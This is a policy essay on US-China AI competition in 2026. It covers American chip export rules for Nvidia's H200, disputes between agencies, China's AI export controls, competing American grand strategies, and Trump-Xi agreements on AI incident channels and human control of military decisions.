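The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses these exports. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse applications to send advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The H200 falls within the rule's limits on processing performance and memory speed, but Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer, exceed them. Exporters must certify that American customers will face no delays and that production for China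 will not take factory capacity from them. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country.

Chinese companies needed a licence to buy restricted chips, even for subsidiaries abroad, but they could rent them from foreign data centres without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips in overseas data centres that provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China. Existing providers have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government fears diversion, unless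 the buyer is American.

The rule's official summary lists no change to the January policy on the H200. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions (Associated Press, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). As of early December, therefore, an American company may apply to sell H200s to China, but a Chinese company can no longer rent large amounts of advanced compute abroad unless the provider has a licence.

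One of the two main aims of these sales is revenue, since H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China face a 25 per cent tariff. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Even if the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised only about $600 million, a trivial sum for the federal government.

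The other aim is to keep China dependent on American chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, largely persuaded President Donald Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips would discourage it from developing its own, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report (Caputo and Curi, 2026). This works only if China buys the chips, and its government has restricted them to protect domestic suppliers. In November, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, and Nvidia then stopped shipping them. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

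Beijing had already required companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland, James (2026) reported in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. But Washington's January rule kept the presumption that licenses for Chinese companies' sites abroad would be refused. Together, the two policies left the companies few places other than Hong Kong and Macau where they could readily use those chips.

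The sales work against denial, the attempt to keep compute from Chinese developers and the Chinese armed forces. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian article that cites Bloomberg, reports that Washington had approved 272,000 AI chips for Chinese customers by May. Some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies that assist the Chinese military. The sales could also leave fewer chips for American buyers. The January conditions address this risk, but outsiders will struggle to verify a promise about capacity because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes.

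A government could combine sales with denial by selling older chips, withholding newer ones and deciding how large a gap to keep. American officials have not described the gap consistently. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) reports a 13 November interview in which Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s". The administration had allowed sales of the H200, which is above the H100, since January.

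### Which departments want what

The departments disagree most sharply about chips that reach China through other countries. Bessent said the Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, on an export control list. Commerce, which controls the list, had not acted. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under American export law seriously.

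Unnamed officials told Caputo and Curi that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November. They said that in the Oval Office in November, Lutnick warned Trump that the action would start a trade war with China, and everyone else present disagreed. Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the room, according to the officials, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back." A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick earlier that day.

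Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections.

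The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits two bodies outside Commerce, the Treasury and the National Security Council, with writing the eventual rule on renting. Days earlier, the bureau had postponed until January 2027 separate restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies.

On this evidence, American policy fails the coordination test for most of 2026. Advisers argued in front of the president and he chose, as under Eisenhower, but the department responsible did not carry out his choice. The November rule partly corrected this, after another department took over the drafting. The rule also hurts friendly countries and American suppliers. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, and it expects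 Chinese developers to do more of their training in China.

### Central direction in China

China's government has more direct control over money and companies. Its finance ministry and state banks paid for the 344-billion-yuan chip fund, and it can tell internet companies not to buy American chips even when they need them. This policy gives chipmakers a protected market but leaves model developers with less compute, which suggests that the government puts self-sufficiency ahead of faster progress in models.

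China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 are more carefully balanced. The commerce and science ministries jointly proposed adding 40 technologies to the export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive state data, and from AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Other technologies would need a licence. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

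AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the ministries' controls would cover installing a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. They would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. Foreigners could therefore keep using Chinese models while the know-how behind the most sensitive ones stayed in China. These two aims are compatible in principle, but much will depend on how officials treat new open-weight models, since releasing one puts a complete working copy abroad.

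A document written jointly by two ministries shows that they agreed on the text, but it reveals little about what either wanted beforehand. Reporters learned of the dispute in Washington over chips within a week, partly because officials there leak and give television interviews. A similar dispute in Beijing might never become public, so the Chinese government's apparent unity is weak evidence of coordination.

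China's trouble with coordination is clearest in the provinces. When the central government names an industry as a priority, local officials compete to build it, often with borrowed money and without regard to what their neighbours are building. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

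## What the competition is for, and the strategies that follow

Ministries can work towards the same goal only if someone has set one. The United States and China have both published AI plans, but large parts of these plans are about where each country stands relative to its rivals, not what it would do with that position.

### What the two governments want

The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It promised that victory would bring prosperity and national security. In its National Security Strategy of the same year, it wrote that AI "will decide the future of military power", a line that Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen quote in *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

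Dominance is a position rather than an end, so officials cannot tell from that goal alone how large a lead is enough or what they may sacrifice to get it. Prosperity and security are ends, but these documents state them too broadly for anyone to tell when the country has achieved them.

American officials have also meant different things by winning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a belief in the Biden administration that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work, might dominate permanently. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". The first aim favours keeping chips at home, while the second favours exporting them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered a third purpose in November 2026, when he called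 the American lead the best defence against Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China's 2017 plan also aimed for a position, that of a world leader in AI by 2030. The State Council came closer to stating a purpose in its AI Plus initiative of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through industry to raise growth and cope with demographic decline. The initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans). In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive turned scholar, says its targets are adoption across 70 per cent of industry within about five years and 90 per cent within about ten. The State Council's own deadlines are earlier, 2027 and 2030, and cover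 the use of smart devices and AI agents.

Xi's speeches are more ambitious. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) reports that he told the Politburo in 2018 that AI would affect whether China could seize the opportunities of a new industrial transformation. More recently he has presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, according to *Tokenpolitik*, another CSIS essay, by Jensen and Yasir Atalan.

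*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, argues that no government has a clear vision of what winning would look like. That is a little unfair to China, whose domestic targets are specific enough to check. But neither China nor the United States has explained what international position would satisfy it.

### The argument for racing

People who would put the race at the centre of American strategy rely on three premises: AI will decide the balance of power, a country that gets ahead will stay ahead, and China wants that lead too. If all three are true, the United States should devote its money, talent and diplomacy to staying ahead, because it could not recover from falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of compute and electricity. Transformer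 notes that he soon started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres.

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for Foreign Affairs. The article treats three premises as open questions: whether AI will lead to superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier.

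AI might instead be what they call "bounded and jagged". It would be brilliant at mathematics or coding but weaker at judgement or physical work, and progress would eventually stall for a while. Graylin adds that even a superhuman system would need data, tools and experiments before it could discover much, and experiments take time. This makes a sudden takeover less likely, but it doesn't make AI less important. Models have improved so quickly in 2026 that an early plateau looks unlikely, though they could keep improving unevenly.

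The belief in a lasting lead depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors and the leader's advantage keeps growing. But rivals can steal a model, imitate it or find cheaper ways to train their own. Graylin says that Chinese developers score within 2 or 3 per cent of American ones on standard tests while spending $50 billion to $80 billion a year, compared with more than $1 trillion in the United States. He also cites a Chinese food-delivery company that trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Huawei chips.

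Test scores can understate the gap between models, because strong models all score near the top of a test that has become too easy. A gap of a few months could also matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself. Still, history gives little reason to expect a lead to last. CNAS, which wants the United States to extend its advantage as far as possible, concedes that the country's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived.

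The evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI is mixed. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which, according to Transformer, a serious state programme to build AGI would need. Graylin argues that a government in a hurry would have bought the H200 chips that Washington offered, which he thinks are about twice as good as Huawei's. But a government that expected a long race might also turn them down and build up its own chip industry first, for fear that Washington would cut off supplies halfway through. Jensen and Atalan point to a Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on AI infrastructure. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and companies can race even if their government does not.

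The conclusion requires all three premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all three are true would be only about 51 per cent. They aren't fully independent, since Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. A 51 per cent chance of permanent inferiority would still be reason enough to prepare, but not to base the whole strategy on one forecast.

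### One policy in eight futures

Each of Sullivan and Feldman's questions has two answers, which together give eight possible worlds.

| AI progress | Catching up | China | The resulting contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Between an arms race and a space race |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the frontier |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Powerful AI spreads everywhere |
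| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead |
| Bounded | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race |
| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread systems abroad |
| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest over deployment, as with 5G |

A crash programme to build the most powerful model, like the Manhattan Project, makes sense if superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is also pursuing it. In that case, Sullivan and Feldman would consider mobilising public money, imposing military secrecy and using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Even a very expensive programme could be worth it, because a lead might last.

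If AI is bounded and easy to copy, the same programme would buy a few months' advantage at enormous expense. The secrecy would also be harmful, because the United States would gain more by publishing or widely licensing safe models so that other countries did not depend on Chinese ones. The money would be better spent helping foreign customers build data centres and networks.

If rivals can soon copy whatever a single national project builds, the case for such a project is weaker, even if nothing else changes. The United States might still need to race, because even a short period in which China alone had superintelligence could be dangerous. But it would also have to spend heavily on protecting computer networks, infrastructure and public health.

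Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then guard against the worst outcomes in the others. They favour policies that work in several worlds or that a government can reverse. Their goal is to use AI to strengthen security, widely shared prosperity and democratic values, and they treat a technological lead as one way to achieve it.

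Timing is the main difficulty with this advice. A crash programme takes years, and convincing evidence that superintelligence is near may arrive too late to start one. A government therefore has to pay for some preparations while it still doubts they are necessary, and it cannot work out from the eight worlds how much to spend.

### Four strategies

Other proposals are more definite. Sullivan's *The Tech High Ground* (2026) sets out a broad programme. Lonergan and Jensen recommend restraint, a grand strategy of few military commitments abroad that relies on geography, nuclear deterrence and economic strength. The usual alternative is primacy, the attempt to remain the world's strongest power. Jensen and Atalan want the United States to build AI infrastructure around the world, while CNAS wants it to seek both technical superiority and moral leadership.

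| Proposal | End | Main means | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan | Security and opportunity for Americans | Industrial policy, military innovation, exports of American technology, limited cooperation with China | Too few priorities |
| Lonergan and Jensen | A secure homeland and a strong economy | Investment at home, economic partnerships, a smaller military | Dependence on Taiwan |
| Jensen and Atalan | An American-led economic and security order | Publicly backed AI infrastructure abroad | No measure of success |
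| CNAS | AI that advances democratic values | The largest possible lead, and a hopeful message to other countries | No point at which the lead is enough |

Sullivan thinks the United States has concentrated on inventing things first, while China has sought control of materials and products that other economies cannot do without, such as processed rare earths and batteries. Like Paine, he expects the contest to last decades, and he doubts either side will ever be able to declare victory. He would restore federal research spending to 1960s levels, guarantee minimum prices for strategic goods, and keep strict export controls on a few technologies.

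He admits that the United States struggles to carry out such plans. Permits can delay construction by a decade, and investors prefer software to factories. But his agenda covers biotechnology and clean energy as well as computing, and near the end he writes, "There is no party or faction whose goals are not on this agenda." He presents this as a strength, but it suggests he has not decided whose goals to cut when money runs short.

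Lonergan and Jensen argue that Chinese AI is not an existential threat, and that a gap in AI between the two countries matters only if it is large enough to endanger the American homeland. They therefore recommend that the United States invest in data, compute and cheap energy, and use AI to replace some of its soldiers and reduce the defence budget. Their argument is persuasive if AI's capabilities stay limited. Superintelligence could undermine it, because a system that could find hidden submarines or disable command networks would weaken the nuclear deterrent on which a strategy of restraint depends.

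Taiwan is a problem for restraint even without superintelligence. Lonergan and Jensen acknowledge that the United States cannot easily replace the island's chipmakers, and they want partnerships that secure access to such suppliers. They do not say whether the United States should fight for Taiwan. A commercial partnership will not stop an invasion, and a promise to defend the island is the sort of commitment that restraint is meant to avoid.

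*Tokenpolitik* takes its name from tokens, the small pieces of text, sound or images that AI models process. Jensen and Atalan expect the country that builds the AI stack, the layers of energy, chips, data centres, models and applications behind AI services, to gain power. They propose a programme that would answer to both the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. The State Department would choose priority countries, Commerce would assemble groups of companies, and two federal lenders, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, would help pay. Possible sites include the Caucasus and Southeast Asia.

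This is a serious answer to the coordination problem, although Washington's November licensing rule for chips going to countries such as Indonesia and Malaysia would complicate a Southeast Asian cluster. Jensen and Atalan complain that current policy lacks a theory of victory, but they do not say how many clusters would be enough or what influence each should bring. The Suez Canal, their own historical example, is a reason for caution because building infrastructure abroad did not guarantee control of it. A French-led company built the canal, Britain bought Egypt's 44 per cent stake in 1875, and Egypt nationalised the canal in 1956. American data centres can also run Chinese models, as many American companies already do on American platforms.

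Jensen co-wrote both this proposal and the case for restraint, with different colleagues. Both prefer economic networks to traditional alliances and give private companies a large role. The two are compatible as long as the foreign clusters remain commercial. But Jensen and Atalan also want a "security architecture" and a contest to outflank China, whereas Lonergan and Jensen prefer investment at home and a less punitive approach to Beijing. If American agencies depended on a data centre in the Caucasus, the United States would have to defend it, and commitments of that kind can overstretch a power that is trying to practise restraint.

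CNAS is most concerned with what people will do with AI. It examines the rules of war, state power, human genetic engineering and catastrophic accidents, and argues that other countries will judge the United States and China by how they handle these issues. China's surveillance technology gives it a clearer model to offer, while democracies have been slow to show how AI could improve democratic government. CNAS therefore proposes a fund worth 15 per cent of China's estimated spending on authoritarian technology. It also advises American diplomats to talk less about risk, because many developing countries suspect that safety rules will hold them back.

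CNAS expects little cooperation from Beijing, so it concludes that even near-equality between the two countries would be dangerous and calls for "decisive technical superiority". That goal is hard to reconcile with its concern about accidents, because a country trying to extend its lead without limit always has a reason to cut corners on safety. CNAS replies that the competition has already begun and that nobody has a better workable alternative.

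### Whether "race" is the right word

Graylin disagrees that racing is the only workable course. He calls it "complete BS" that China would charge ahead if the United States slowed down, and notes that Chinese officials have checked more than 700 models before release and can hold developers liable for harm. China does regulate its companies strictly, but officials also check models for political messages, so the rules are better evidence that Beijing will delay a product than that it would slow frontier research.

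Transformer traces how American companies promoted the race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, and opponents of a 2024 California bill on safety testing used much the same argument. Nvidia appealed to American victory when it opposed export controls, and Anthropic supported the controls by warning of the danger of a Chinese victory.

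The history should make readers suspicious of anyone who uses China to justify a policy they already wanted. It doesn't show that the competition is imaginary, because a warning can be true even if the people giving it benefit from it. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and RAND, two institutions that helped shape Biden's approach to China.

Even if the race began partly as a story, the two countries can make it real by acting on it. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that the first line of the AI Action Plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The critics are right that a race towards a single finish line poorly describes what Beijing has published. Sullivan's view fits the evidence better because it treats the countries as rivals without assuming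 a single finish line. They compete over chips, customers and military power whether or not both are pursuing AGI.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Rivals can still share some goals. Graylin wants the two governments to run hotlines so that neither mistakes a terrorist's cyberattack for an attack by the other, warn each other about weaknesses in their banks and power grids, and stop laboratory machines from making dangerous viruses.

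Trump and Xi took a small step in this direction when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced the same two measures in almost the same words but called AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

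The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the remarks AsiaOne quotes, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and later only of launching major operations, which leaves the scope unclear. A rule covering every decision would ban a drone that chooses its own targets, but one covering only major operations might allow it if a person had ordered the attack.

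The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention a military agreement. There is a precedent for one. In 2024, Sullivan recalls, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

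In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government announced a limit on training powerful models or a way to check what the other was doing.

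These results are still slightly better than CNAS expected in 2025, when it rated the potential for cooperation on the rules of war as low and on catastrophic risks as medium-low. An incident channel requires few concessions and lets both countries keep any lead they have, so even a government committed to racing can accept one. A promise to keep humans in military decisions could be a greater disadvantage, because machines may react faster than people. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where a written text could settle which decisions the promise covers.
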